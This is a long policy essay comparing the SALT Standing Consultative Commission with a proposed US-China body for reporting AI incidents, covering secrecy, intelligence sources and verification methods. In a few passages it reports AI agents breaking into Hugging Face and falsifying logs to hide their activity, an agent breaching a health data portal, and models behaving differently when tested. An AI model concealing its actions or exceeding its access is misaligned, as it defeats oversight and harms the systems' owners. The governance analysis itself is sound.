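Senator Edmund Muskie thought that people who heard a specific accusation, and then a general assurance that the two sides had resolved everything, were more inclined to believe the accusation. An official who knows why the accusation is wrong may be unable to tell the public.

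Congress knew more about the commission's work than the public did, but less than some senators thought. The foreign affairs, armed services and intelligence committees of each house received a record of any understanding reached in the commission. Senator John Glenn believed that the intelligence committee also received the minutes, and a staff member said they had been told so. Raymond McCrory of the CIA corrected them, explaining that the committee saw intelligence reports on Soviet compliance but not the minutes of the commission or of the American working group that decided what to raise. Congress therefore learned what the commissioners had agreed, but had no routine way to learn which questions the administration had dropped.

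The rule was also less strict than it looked. Graybeal testified that during the negotiation of this "very controversial paragraph" it had been made clear that neither commissioner had a veto over the US government. He said Washington could publish the results, or even the proceedings, if it decided that doing so was in its interest. The wording partly supports him, since it restricts the commission and does not mention the two governments. But a privacy rule offers little protection if either government can publish the proceedings on its own.

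The Soviets interpreted the rule more strictly. Before the special session of 1975, American publications speculated about Soviet "violations" that the commission was about to discuss. The Soviets complained, and seem to have objected most to articles that looked officially sanctioned. In March 1978 they complained again, because the US government had published its own paper on SALT I compliance. The Americans replied that they had to keep the public informed. By July 1979 the Soviets had not formally raised the matter again, but the two governments had still not agreed on what the rule covered. In the 1980s the US government made its accusations openly.

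### A draft mandate for AI

An AI version of these functions would depend on the agreement it served. The table assumes a short agreement on reporting AI incidents.

| Function under SALT | Possible AI version | Counterpart? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Compliance and ambiguous situations | Consider whether a party should have sent a warning, and unexplained events that may be AI incidents | Yes |
| (b) Voluntary information | Provide further facts about an incident or about domestic reporting rules | Yes |
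| (c) Unintended interference with technical means | None | No clear counterpart |
| (d) Changes in the strategic situation | Consider new AI capabilities that make the list of incidents out of date | Yes |
| (e) Procedures and dates for dismantling | Agree on the form, content and deadlines of warnings | For procedures, but not for dismantling |
| (f) Viability and amendments | Consider changes to the reporting agreement | Yes |
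| (g) Further limits | Refer proposals for new commitments to the AI dialogue | In part |
| SALT II: unintended impeding of verification | Consider secrecy rules that stop a party from sending a warning | Only a loose one |
| SALT II: twice-yearly notifications | Report changes in domestic rules and the number of incidents handled | Yes |
| SALT II: shared database | Keep a joint register of warnings and their status | In part, since it would list events and not forces |

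Function (c) has no clear counterpart because neither government has an accepted way of watching the other's AI systems from a distance. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but it cannot show what a model inside is doing. To find out, a government would probably have to spy on companies or break into their networks, and no rival would promise not to interfere with such methods. The body would have to rely mainly on what each side chose to tell it and on evidence from victims, and even that evidence may be unreliable. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* relays a Reuters report that the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. One of the body's first procedures under (e) should therefore be a rule on preserving records after an incident.

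The dismantling half of (e) also does not carry over to AI. A country can dismantle a missile silo where satellites can see it, but it has no comparable way to prove that it has deleted the last copy of a model. If the two governments ever agreed to withdraw a dangerous system, they would need a different kind of assurance.

Function (d) would probably matter more than it did under SALT. The weapons covered by the Interim Agreement took years to build, so its categories aged slowly. A list of AI incidents could be out of date within a year. A list drafted around chatbot misuse, for example, might have left out the Hugging Face break-in, which VOA says involved nearly 700 autonomous agents. The body should have to review the list at every regular session.

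Some subjects belong under (d) even though they are not incidents. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent has said that future discussions could address uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. One government can report an agent's escape from control to another, but the spread of a capability is a trend, which the body could discuss without asking whether anyone had failed to report it.

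Function (a) needs careful drafting because a government that warns of an incident also admits to it. In Deccan Herald's *Tech rivalry, distrust sap summit hopes for Trump-Xi AI push*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, suggests a no-blame hotline for suspected AI incidents. Such a hotline could be compatible with compliance questions if the mandate separated the incident from the duty to report it. The body could then hear a complaint that a government had stayed silent about an incident, but not a complaint about an incident the government had warned of in time. Without that distinction, the safest course for each government would be to say nothing and hope that the other did not notice.

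The memorandum's rules on meetings need little change, but the phrase "reasonable notice" should be replaced with a fixed deadline for holding a requested session, perhaps ten days. Deccan Herald reports American complaints that China has often not answered an existing military hotline. A deadline would at least make a refusal obvious. Urgent warnings would go through the incident channel until the session is held.

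### Who would sit on each side

Neither government has a single agency that can test advanced models, speak on national security and negotiate abroad. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which predates the September summit, calls this an "expertise-authority gap", in which the bodies that know how to evaluate models are not the ones with the power to make decisions.

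On the American side, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department has the most expertise in testing. Several leading companies let it evaluate their models, but participation is voluntary and CAISI cannot block a release. Its standing within the government is also weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations.

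Other agencies also have claims. The Office of the National Cyber Director has tried to take the lead on advanced models, although its main work is defending networks. The National Security Agency has more expertise and influence, but it also conducts offensive cyber operations, which would make it an awkward partner for Beijing. The National Nuclear Security Administration has assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting since 2024. The State Department has an arms control bureau, but arms control specialists led neither delegation at the 2024 Geneva talks.

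Treasury leads for now because the AI dialogue grew out of Bessent's trade talks. Asia Society notes that Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI and that Bessent's small staff will be stretched. But he has access to the president, which CAISI does not.

In October the president added another contender by putting Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. WBOI's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) lists its other members as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the government's personnel director and the Pentagon's research chief. None of them comes from Treasury, State or Commerce. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, the force has 120 days to produce a report, and its work includes reviewing how the government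 learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that the force set up a committee on reporting and response at its first meeting. The force may therefore shape the domestic reporting system that American warnings to China would depend on, while Treasury conducts the talks.

Authority in Beijing is just as scattered. The Cyberspace Administration registers generative AI services and requires security assessments, but it sits within the party's system of information control. Other ministries handle industrial policy, planning, research, policing and state security, and the armed forces have their own channel. The foreign ministry speaks for China in international AI talks, but Asia Society judges that it lacks the technical capacity, rank and budget to direct the other bodies. According to Deccan Herald,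 China suggested in May that Bessent and Liao Min, a vice finance minister, lead a dialogue, although neither man's ministry specialises in AI.

The two countries' technical bodies do not match either. CAISI is a government agency, while its nearest Chinese equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks. The association does not test models itself, although some of its members do. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, so inviting its experts would be awkward.

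The American side of the commission also had no single agency behind it. It had a commissioner, advisers from five parts of the government and one set of instructions. The two sides worked together even though they were organized differently. An AI body could likewise tolerate different kinds of institution in Washington and Beijing, provided that someone in each capital could settle disagreements among the agencies and tell the commissioner what to say. It is currently unclear who would do this in Washington, and probably in Beijing too.

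The president could reasonably appoint an American commissioner for this job alone, with a deputy from CAISI. Bessent has too much else to do, and trade bargaining could easily take over a body he led. Clayton has the necessary access, but a body led by the head of American intelligence would look to Beijing like an attempt to gather intelligence. Graybeal likewise warned against letting the Soviets use the commission to find out what American intelligence knew. An intelligence officer should sit among the advisers, as one did in Geneva. On the Chinese side, a commissioner from He Lifeng's trade team or the foreign ministry would need a deputy from the Cyberspace Administration or another agency with power over the AI companies.

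The people who understand an advanced AI model mostly work for the company that made it, whereas in 1973 the people who understood the missiles worked for the government or under contract to it. The commission's design does not resolve this difference. Its rule that each side could invite experts would admit a company's engineers, but a company might not want to explain its failures to a foreign government, and its competitors might object if it alone had a seat.

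### Privacy when companies hold the secrets

The case for privacy is in some ways stronger for AI than it was for missiles. A warning may describe a security flaw that the affected companies have not yet fixed, and publishing it would show criminals where to attack. The warning may also reveal a developer's trade secrets. A government will also be more willing to admit an accident if its rival cannot use the admission against it in public.

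But paragraph 8 kept information only from outsiders, and with AI the main worry is what the other government learns. Clayton warned in October that AI developers face spying by both commercial rivals and foreign states, Asianet Newsable reports. An American official who described an unrepaired flaw to a Chinese counterpart would reveal it to a country that Washington accuses of hacking American infrastructure, and Chinese officials have similar suspicions of the United States. The agreement should therefore limit the contents of a warning. It could require the time of the incident, the kind of system involved, the damage and whether the incident was still under way, and exclude the model's design and the method of attack. If the victim needs technical details to stop an attack, the developer could send them directly.

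Secrecy would exclude several groups with a stake in the discussions. The first is the companies whose products and losses the governments would be discussing. A developer could not correct its government's mistakes if it did not know what the government had told the other side. Each government should therefore have to consult the company concerned before answering a question about it. It should not have to do so before sending an urgent warning, because a company could delay the warning to protect its reputation.

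Legislatures would have a stronger claim to information than they had under SALT. Clayton's force is to recommend improvements under existing authorities, according to Cybernews, but requiring American companies to report incidents may well need an act of Congress. Members are unlikely to support that requirement if they can't find out what the government does with the reports. Telling committees only about final understandings, as was done under SALT, would not be enough. A small group of members from both parties should also see the list of questions each side has raised and how long each has been open.

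Other countries are the hardest group to accommodate. SALT limited weapons that belonged to the two parties, but an AI incident can begin in one country and cause damage in a third. VOA reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Under a strict version of paragraph 8, American and Chinese officials could discuss such a case without telling Australia. China would have trouble defending that in public, since it wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. The rule should let either government warn a country affected by an incident without the other's permission, provided it does not disclose what the other has said about the incident.

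The two governments should also define what "private" covers, which the commission left open. They could keep the discussions confidential but publish any agreed definition or procedure unless it would expose a current security flaw. They could also state in the rules whether either government may publish its own account of a dispute, and how much notice it must give. Washington would probably insist on the right to publish, as it did in 1978, and Beijing should know this before its officials speak candidly.

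## Noticing a problem and deciding to raise it

Either commissioner could bring up a matter without notice, but Buchheim told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that neither he nor his staff decided which questions to raise. The president decided, after intelligence analysts had noticed something and several agencies had argued about what it meant. Graybeal could only guess how the Soviet side decided, but he assumed from the answers he received that compliance questions reached the Politburo.

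### From a finding to an instruction

Before the SALT talks began, the US government set up the Verification Panel, an interagency group under the National Security Council that studied SALT questions, especially how to check compliance. The panel also helped shape the limits themselves. The State Department's *Minutes of a Verification Panel Meeting*, from the SALT I negotiations, record that the panel agreed to present Nixon with three versions of a freeze on offensive weapons.

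Someone also had to work out what the limits meant before anyone could spot a breach. According to later State Department minutes, shortly before the agreements went to Congress in June 1972, the panel told its working group to draft an interpretation of when the Soviets had to begin dismantling old launchers. The draft was to count from the start of construction on the next new submarine. The procedures the commission agreed in 1974 counted from the start of a submarine's sea trials, which come much later. An analyst still using the first interpretation would have reported delays that the agreed rules allowed.

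By 1979 the council's Special Coordination Committee had taken over the panel's role. A State Department report from that July, printed with the Senate hearing, describes the process. Intelligence agencies compared everything they collected with the wording of the agreements. If something looked doubtful, a working group of the committee reviewed the evidence and made a recommendation. The heads of the agencies joined in if necessary, and the president decided whether to raise the question. The commissioner then received instructions, and the same groups guided each later reply.

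The United States could take a long time to raise a problem after noticing it. In 1973 American analysts found that the Soviets were digging extra silos of an unfamiliar design, about 150 of them, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978). They also began testing a new missile, the SS-19, that April. The United States did not raise either matter until early 1975. The delay over the SS-19 was partly technical, because analysts could not at first measure the missile's volume with any precision. Agencies also disagreed about how to approach the Soviets.

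The United States did not raise every suspected violation with the Soviets. In 1975 there were signs that the Soviets might be blinding American satellites with something like a laser, which would have broken the promise not to interfere with them. Analysts concluded that the satellites had detected large fires along broken gas pipelines. The United States did not raise the matter, though American newspapers kept reporting it as a Soviet violation.

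### Choosing what to ask

Senator Muskie asked whether the government had guidelines for these decisions. Buchheim offered a few common-sense tests. A question should not endanger intelligence sources, annoy everyone over something trivial, or use more intelligence resources than the answer was worth. It also had to relate to the terms of an existing agreement, because simply asking the other side what it was doing somewhere "would lead to madness". Beyond that, he thought the decision was, and probably should be, ad hoc.

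The US government did not apply the test about trivial questions very strictly. It complained that the Soviets had reported some old test launchers as fully dismantled when they were not, although it believed reactivating them would have had no strategic significance. It raised the issue because it wanted the Soviets to take more care with later reports.

Graybeal's main rule was to raise a question as soon as the facts were straight. He thought that delay bred suspicion and might encourage the Soviets to test American will. But he also warned against rushing to accuse the Soviets as harshly as possible, because the accusation could hurt the United States instead. US intelligence agencies did make mistakes. Before one session, they expected the Soviets to report six submarine launchers above the threshold at which the Soviets had to dismantle older ones. The Soviets reported 23, and the agencies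 then confirmed that figure.

Graybeal also advised officials to anticipate the other side's response and examine their own country's programmes before they complained. The Soviets tended to answer complaints with their own, and some American practices were open to question. From 1973, for instance, American crews modernising Minuteman missile silos covered them with prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet. The United States was worried about Soviet concealment at the time, and the Soviets could point to the shelters in reply. Graybeal considered the shelters the only legitimate concern the Soviets raised.

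Senator John Glenn suspected that a president who had spent heavily on promoting SALT II would not want to report violations of it soon afterwards. Graybeal disagreed, saying that people who believed in an agreement had the most reason to clear up doubts early, because a neglected question would get worse and undermine the agreement. That is a sensible account of what a president ought to want over several years, but Glenn was worried about what a president would want in the first few months.

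The Heritage Foundation objected to the approach as a whole. It argued that technical arguments about individual provisions could obscure what Soviet behaviour revealed about Soviet aims, and that relying on them without considering the politics could be self-defeating. This is a reasonable point about how a president should judge an adversary, but it is less useful for deciding what to say in the commission, where a delegate can answer a question about a silo but can do little with one about his country's general attitude.

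### The agenda for October 1985

The CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985) gives a detailed example of these choices. It contains a paper that an interagency committee sent to the White House on 28 September 1985, eleven days before the commission's 29th session. By then both governments treated the unratified SALT II treaty as a political commitment, and President Ronald Reagan had accused the Soviets of breaking it.

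The CIA official who forwarded the paper to his director said the executive branch was "highly fractured" and had been for several years. He expected the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, to work with Reagan to settle the agencies' disagreements without another interagency meeting. The paper records the agencies' advice but not what Reagan decided.

The agencies agreed to pursue eight subjects, among them a large radar at Krasnoyarsk and the encryption of signals from missile tests. They agreed to drop one, and they had common answers ready for six Soviet complaints. They disagreed about whether to raise seven others:

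| Question | For raising it | Against raising it |
|---|---|---|
| Payload of a new submarine missile | Defense | State, Joint Chiefs, arms control agency, CIA director, commissioner |
| Possible deployment of the SS-16 missile | Defense | State, Joint Chiefs, arms control agency, commissioner |
| Biological weapons | Defense, Joint Chiefs | State, arms control agency, commissioner |
| How to count mobile missiles | State, commissioner | Defense, Joint Chiefs, arms control agency |
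| Backfire bomber | Defense | State, Joint Chiefs, arms control agency, commissioner |
| Rapid reloading of ABM launchers | Defense, Joint Chiefs | State, arms control agency, commissioner |
| Mobile missiles at former launch sites | State, Defense, Joint Chiefs, arms control agency | Commissioner |

The Defense Department wanted to raise six of the seven. It argued, for example, that if the United States dropped the reloading question without an explanation, the Soviets would conclude that their denials had been good enough. The State Department usually replied that repeating a question without new evidence would gain nothing. Both arguments have some force, but the Defense Department's could be made against dropping any question, and if it always prevailed, the agenda could only grow.

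The Backfire dispute shows how hard it is to establish the facts. The Soviets had promised not to build more than 30 of these bombers a year. In February 1985 Reagan told Congress that they were building slightly more, and the Americans said the same at the commission's spring session. By September, analysts estimated production for 1984 and early 1985 at about 28 a year, give or take several aircraft. They still had evidence that earlier production had exceeded 30 a year, but the margin of error was larger than the alleged excess. Graybeal's rule would have favoured a more cautious question in the spring.

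The United States told the Soviets at nine sessions that their conduct under the biological weapons convention could affect progress on strategic arms. The Soviets answered that the subject did not belong in the commission, and the State Department agreed that it was outside the mandate. The subject would also have failed Buchheim's test, which required an issue to relate to an agreement that the commission served.

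Graybeal also had a rule against making the settlement of one question depend on another. The State Department proposed something close to such a linkage. The United States believed that the Soviets had exceeded their SALT II total of 2,504 missile launchers and bombers. The Soviets said that they had turned some old Bison bombers into tankers, which would not count. They also wanted an additional procedure for dismantling submarine launchers. The State Department suggested accepting that procedure if the Soviets agreed to rules for bombers that could force them to scrap up to 30 Bisons or an equal number of other weapons.

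The Defense Department objected that the United States would be rewarding the Soviets for doing what they were already obliged to do. This is the best argument for Graybeal's rule, because a government that gains concessions by correcting a breach has a reason to commit another. But the State Department also had a point, since there were no agreed procedures for converting bombers, and without them the two sides would probably keep arguing about which aircraft were tankers. It was reasonable to negotiate conversion procedures, but safer to do so without offering the submarine procedure in return.

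After an elaborate review, much of the advice was to repeat what the American delegation had said in the spring. On Krasnoyarsk, the commissioner would restate Reagan's finding of a violation and again demand that the Soviets dismantle the radar. If they offered nothing significant and new, he could stop discussing it for the rest of the session.

### Asking without revealing how one knows

Raising a compliance question reveals something about the questioner's intelligence capabilities. The Soviets could learn that a satellite had detected a particular site, or that it had missed the one next to it. Graybeal warned against revealing such information, partly because he thought Soviet uncertainty about American monitoring was one of the best deterrents to cheating.

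The senior intelligence officer on the American delegation represented the director of central intelligence, but the protection of sources began in Washington. Officials there considered the risk of exposing them as soon as they had a possible question, and that risk largely determined how they put the question to the Soviets.

In the 1985 dispute over ABM launchers, American officials disagreed about how much detail to give the Soviets. The American side had said that the Soviets reloaded launchers in "a relatively short period of time" during 1983. The Soviet commissioner replied that this was unclear and could mean an hour, a day or a full year. The Defense Department wanted to give him a date. The CIA director objected that Soviet test personnel must know when their own tests took place, and that the two sides could discuss reload times using the treaty's negotiating record, without American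 measurements.

Missile test signals were a more delicate subject. During a test flight a missile transmits data about its performance, and the United States listened in. SALT II prohibited encrypting these signals when doing so impeded verification. The Soviets asked which channels the Americans needed, but a reply would have revealed which channels were worth hiding. Graybeal had foreseen this "slippery slope" in 1979. Instead of answering, the American delegation asked the Soviets to return to the practices in effect when the two governments signed the treaty, which let it make a specific request without revealing which channels it needed.

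Vague questions, however, are hard to answer. When the American side expressed concern about Soviet air-defence research, the Soviets said they could not give a substantive answer because they did not know what the concern was based on. That may have been an excuse, but an innocent government would have had the same difficulty.

Graybeal testified in 1979 that he knew of no case in which protecting sources had stopped the United States from raising a question and defending its position. By 1985 that could no longer be assumed. Reagan had found that a new Soviet submarine missile was a technical violation of SALT II, but the government had decided before each of the previous two sessions not to mention it. Five of the six participants listed in the table again advised silence to protect sources. The Defense Department considered the risk to sources manageable because the United States had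 publicly announced for years which Soviet missiles could carry several warheads.

The commissioner's only objection in the table followed the same reasoning as Graybeal's warning. The Soviets seemed to be building bases for mobile missiles at former launch sites, and he thought that asking again while analysts were still assessing the evidence might reveal how unsure they were.

### When cheating pays

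Graybeal did not believe that the Soviets would sign an agreement they would have to break to reach their military objectives, but he expected them to do everything it allowed. If they considered going further, they would have to weigh the military gain against the disadvantages of cheating. Secrecy would probably delay the programme and make it more expensive, and the weapon would probably be less reliable because its builders could not test it in the best way. There was also always some risk of being caught, which would damage the government politically.

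Graybeal gave no formula, but his reasoning amounts to a comparison. A government has a reason to cheat if

*G* > *C* + *p* × *L*

where *G* is the gain from cheating, *C* is the cost of doing it secretly, *p* is the probability of being caught and *L* is the political loss if that happens. For a large missile force, *C* and *p* are both high. Even the Heritage Foundation, which was critical of SALT, thought it implausible that the Soviets would install 150 illegal missiles, because they knew that so large a programme would be discovered.

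The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* later rejected the idea that the mere possibility of detection had deterred violations. The Krasnoyarsk radar supports this criticism. It was far too big to hide, so the probability of detection, *p*, was close to one, but the Soviets built it anyway and said it was for tracking objects in space. They may have expected this explanation to keep the political loss small. Detection deters only if the side that detects an activity can also show what it is for and make the discovery damaging to the violator.

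Most of this comparison changes for software. Suppose two governments agreed not to train AI models above a certain size without first testing them for dangerous capabilities. A developer that skipped the tests would save time, so the secret programme might be faster than the legal one. The developer could still try out the model on its own computers, where satellites could not detect the testing. It would therefore mostly avoid the loss of reliability that Graybeal expected, though it might miss problems that outside testers or ordinary users would have found.

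The risk of being caught depends on the activity. Training one of the largest models takes many thousands of specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and a large staff, any of which might give it away, whereas copying a finished model or changing its instructions takes very little. If someone discovers a breach, the government can reduce the political loss by blaming a company and claiming not to have known, which nobody would have believed about a missile silo.

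Breaking a duty to report AI incidents only means keeping quiet, which costs nothing and delays nothing, so *C* is roughly zero. But the government also gains fairly little, mainly avoiding embarrassment and protecting some technical information. Even a moderate chance of exposure might therefore be enough to deter it, provided exposure was clearly worse than giving an early warning would have been. Graybeal's first point is also a reason to prefer such a duty to a limit on training. Neither government needs to hide accidents to reach its main objectives in AI, but either might come to think it needed a larger model than the limit allowed.

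### Where a first finding about AI could come from

Under SALT, the first sign of trouble usually came from national technical means, which have no single equivalent for AI. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts the possible methods by how much they depend on the suspected state. Some need little or no access, some need that state's permission, and some need special rules for advanced chips. This division is useful because a government that is hiding something can refuse permission.

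| Source of evidence | What it can show | What it misses | Does it need the other state's consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | Location and rough capacity of a large data centre | What the computers are doing | No |
| Chip sales and customs records | Who bought how many chips | Smuggled, rented or domestically made chips | Not for a state's own exports |
| On-site inspection | Number of chips, operating records, staff accounts | Undeclared sites and altered records | Yes |
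| Monitoring built into or attached to chips | What kind of work the chips did | Chips without the equipment | Yes |
| Model testing | What a model can do | Versions the testers do not have | Not for a publicly available model |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden incidents and internal decisions | Whatever the person did not see | No, but the state can punish them |
| Company reports | Incidents that a company has noticed | Whatever it overlooked or concealed | Yes, for companies in the other state |

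Satellite images can show the land, cooling equipment and strong grid connection that a large data centre needs. The site's power supply also limits how many chips it can run. If each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, uses 1.5 kilowatts, a 150-megawatt site can run at most 100,000 chips. But a site training a new model could look the same as one answering routine questions from customers. This evidence might reveal an undeclared data centre, but it would be almost useless for discovering that an AI agent had escaped from one.

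The records of chip manufacturers and exporters can help analysts estimate how much computing power a country has. These records are more useful to the United States than to China, because American companies design many of the leading chips and the US government licenses exports to China. They become less useful as China makes more of its own chips, or as Chinese companies rent computers abroad. China has no comparable records for American data centres, although American companies publish a good deal about what they build. A body that relied on chip records would therefore leave the United States with much better evidence than China has.

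**Inspections and monitoring hardware** could show what the chips were used for. In an early proposal, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips could save occasional snapshots of a model during training. Inspectors could later compare these with the developer's account of how it trained the model. Governments would also have to track where the chips were, since a hidden stock would defeat the scheme.

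*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A government that got past one layer might still be caught by another. But much of the technology has yet to be built or tested against a determined opponent.

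*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) concludes that states could verify many possible agreements without speculative advances in technology, but some would require them to build monitoring equipment together in and around data centres. The US and China are far from cooperating this closely. In 2026 they had not even defined an incident, and each would suspect the other of using its equipment to steal companies' secrets. SALT had no inspections, so it offers no precedent for negotiating this kind of access.

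**Model testing.** Either government can test models that the other country's companies have released. Finding a dangerous capability would be a good reason to ask whether the developer had tested for it. It would not prove that the developer had skipped the tests, because the developer might have run them badly or accepted the risk. Testing an unreleased model requires the company's cooperation, and a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Analysts would need to record which version they tested and how, since the developer could replace it at any time.

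A whistleblower may be the only person outside a company's management who knows that it concealed an accident. But whistleblowers see only part of what happens, and some have grievances. They are also much easier to expose than a satellite. If American officials named a Chinese laboratory and the date of an incident, its security staff might need to question only a handful of people to find the source. The intelligence officer on an AI delegation would therefore have to be stricter about disclosing dates than the CIA was in 1985. It would often be better to wait until analysts had found the same facts elsewhere, then ask based on that evidence.

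A country's companies can report their own accidents and also supply evidence about the other country's AI systems. A cloud provider or security company may notice an unfamiliar AI agent on its customers' networks well before any intelligence agency does. The company might want to keep the intrusion quiet to protect its reputation, so it may need a promise of confidentiality before it shares its records.

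If the two governments had a duty to report incidents, the first evidence that one had gone unreported would probably come from victims and the companies that protect them. Satellites and chip records are better suited to checking a limit on training or on the number of chips. This is another reason to begin with a reporting duty. A limit on training would have to wait for much better verification, but a reporting duty could start without new monitoring equipment, as long as both governments accepted that some unreported incidents would go undetected.

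Even good evidence from a victim would leave much unexplained. Suppose an AI agent damages an American hospital's computers and investigators establish that it runs on a Chinese model. If the developer had published the model for anyone to download, the operator could be in any country. Washington would need further evidence that the agent came from China before it could say Beijing should have sent a warning. It would also need some reason to think the Chinese authorities knew about the incident, or would have known if their reporting rules had worked.

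American officials might never be able to prove that last point from outside. If they applied Graybeal's rule too strictly, they would never ask. The commission's mandate allowed for this difficulty by covering ambiguous situations as well as compliance. Before asking, Washington needs to establish that the incident happened and that credible evidence links it to China. It could then ask what the Chinese authorities knew without alleging that they had broken the agreement.

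## Working a question through to a settlement

The commissioners began working through compliance questions at the special session of early 1975. Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the Soviet commissioner liked to handle the most sensitive questions in a small meeting with only the deputies and executive secretaries present, although the two sides still exchanged formal statements.

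By 1979 Graybeal could list eight American questions and five Soviet ones. The State Department report that the committee printed with his testimony describes what happened to each. Sometimes the side that asked accepted an explanation. In other cases the activity stopped or changed, or one side admitted a lapse and corrected it. Sometimes the text turned out not to forbid the activity, or the question stayed open.

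| Asked by | Question | Date raised | Observation | Reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | SA-5 radar | Early 1975 | Air-defence radar apparently tracking ballistic missiles | No test in an ABM mode; the treaty allows range instruments | Activity stopped |
| US | "III-X" silos | Early 1975, after earlier notes | About 150 new silos at missile fields | They are launch control posts | Explanation accepted |
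| US | SS-19 missile | Early 1975 | New "light" missile much larger than the old one | The limits on silo size are enough | Text did not forbid it |
| US | Late dismantling | Early 1976 | 41 old launchers unfinished at the deadline | Soviets admitted the delay and set a new date | Lapse admitted and corrected |
| US | Concealment | Early 1975 | More covers and nets at weapons sites | Mixed; test ranges are outside the agreement | Activity changed |
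| US | Radar on Kamchatka | After October 1975 | New ABM radar where test missiles land | The site was already a test range in 1972 | Explanation accepted |
| US | Net at a test range | Early 1977 | Large net over a test silo during conversion | The agreement does not apply | Activity stopped |
| US | Surplus ABM test launchers | After July 1974 | Soviets reported full dismantling too early | None published | Left open |
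| USSR | Minuteman shelters | By January 1975 | Large shelters over American silos | They protect against the weather | Activity changed, then stopped |
| USSR | Privacy of proceedings | Around 1975; again in March 1978 | Press reports and an official American paper | The public needs information | Left open |
| USSR | Atlas and Titan I launchers | Early 1975 | 177 disused launchers, some largely intact | They are obsolete and outside the agreement | Text did not forbid it |
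| USSR | Radar on Shemya Island | 1975 | Large new radar in Alaska | It is for verification, space tracking and early warning | Explanation accepted |
| USSR | Radar site at Malmstrom | After late 1974 | One detail of the dismantling | Americans showed photographs from before and after | Explanation accepted |

Four questions ended with an explanation, four with a change in the activity, and only one with an admission. In two cases the text of the relevant agreement did not forbid the activity, and two questions remained unresolved.

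Some of these classifications are debatable. The Atlas and Titan launchers had been out of use since 1966, and some of the silos had new owners. Senator Frank Church knew of one in Idaho that held pesticides. The State Department says discussion of the launchers stopped in mid-1975, which suggests that the Soviets accepted the American explanation, but Graybeal recalled that they would not drop the matter until SALT II exempted the launchers. The department explains why it complained about the surplus test launchers but reports neither a Soviet reply nor a correction.

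The department also describes a sixth Soviet question, which Graybeal did not list. In October 1978 the Soviets asked whether two new early-warning radars in Massachusetts and California, together with other large American radars, could support a nationwide missile defence. The United States supplied technical information and the Soviets took note of it. The "other" radars presumably included the one on Shemya, so the department may have been too optimistic in believing its earlier answer had removed any concern about Shemya.

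### The SA-5 radar

Graybeal considered this the most important of the American questions. The SA-5 was an air-defence missile, and according to the Heritage Foundation the Soviets had placed it around some 110 urban areas. If they could upgrade it to intercept ballistic missiles, they would already have much of a nationwide missile defence. The ABM Treaty banned tests "in an ABM mode" to guard against this danger.

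In 1973 and 1974, American analysts saw signs that an SA-5 radar was tracking ballistic missiles during test flights. In *Meeting of the National Security Council*, a briefing paper for President Gerald Ford, Kissinger (1975) reported that the Soviets had done this routinely since April 1974 at their Sary Shagan test range. They might have been using the radar only to record the test flights, a use the United States considered legitimate. They might also have been upgrading the SA-5, or gathering data for a new system.

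The United States had made its own case harder to argue. Its unilateral statement of April 1972 on what it would regard as a test in an ABM mode covered radars that tracked a missile during re-entry, but exempted radars used for range safety or instrumentation. The minutes of the National Security Council (1975) show Kissinger telling Ford that the Soviets might have violated the treaty without violating the American statement. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger called it "a true ambiguity". He suggested that a radar operator might track anything that came into view, but CIA Director William Colby said the activity was more regular than that.

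The American delegation raised the question at the end of the special session. The Soviets replied that they had not tested any air-defence radar in an ABM mode, and that the treaty did not limit the use of such radars for range safety or instrumentation. Buchheim told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the Soviets had carefully worded their defence to fit the American statement without mentioning it. The activity stopped soon after the reply.

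The Heritage Foundation objected that the Soviets had already carried out more than a dozen tests, enough to collect the information they wanted. Nothing in the published record refutes this. The complaint came too late if the Soviets were gathering data for a new system, but in time if they were upgrading the SA-5, because the State Department expected an upgrade to require many more tests and visible changes to other parts of the system, which never appeared. The Heritage Foundation also found it strange that the Soviets would test the radar extensively and never the missile, which is a reason to doubt that they were upgrading the SA-5 but is consistent with gathering data. The United States never established which they were doing, though the two commissioners later agreed on a definition of a test in an ABM mode.

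### The III-X silos

If the 150 extra silos had been for missiles, they would have seriously violated the freeze on ICBM launchers. The Soviets said the extra silos were control posts from which crews would launch missiles in other silos. The two governments exchanged several notes about them before the special session.

The evidence was mixed. The silos had quick-opening doors and a suspension system like a launcher's, but they also had communication lines, tunnels, underground buildings and a great deal of electronic equipment. General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the National Security Council that if this was a disguise, the Soviets were spending a lot of money on it. Carl Duckett of the CIA said the agency had always believed the silos were control posts.

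The United States raised the matter anyway because it worried about what the Soviets might do later. Colby thought the Soviets could strip out a silo and install a missile in about six months. According to Kissinger, the American delegation said it would be satisfied if the Soviets destroyed the old control posts and changed the doors. The Soviets answered that American satellites could confirm what the silos were for.

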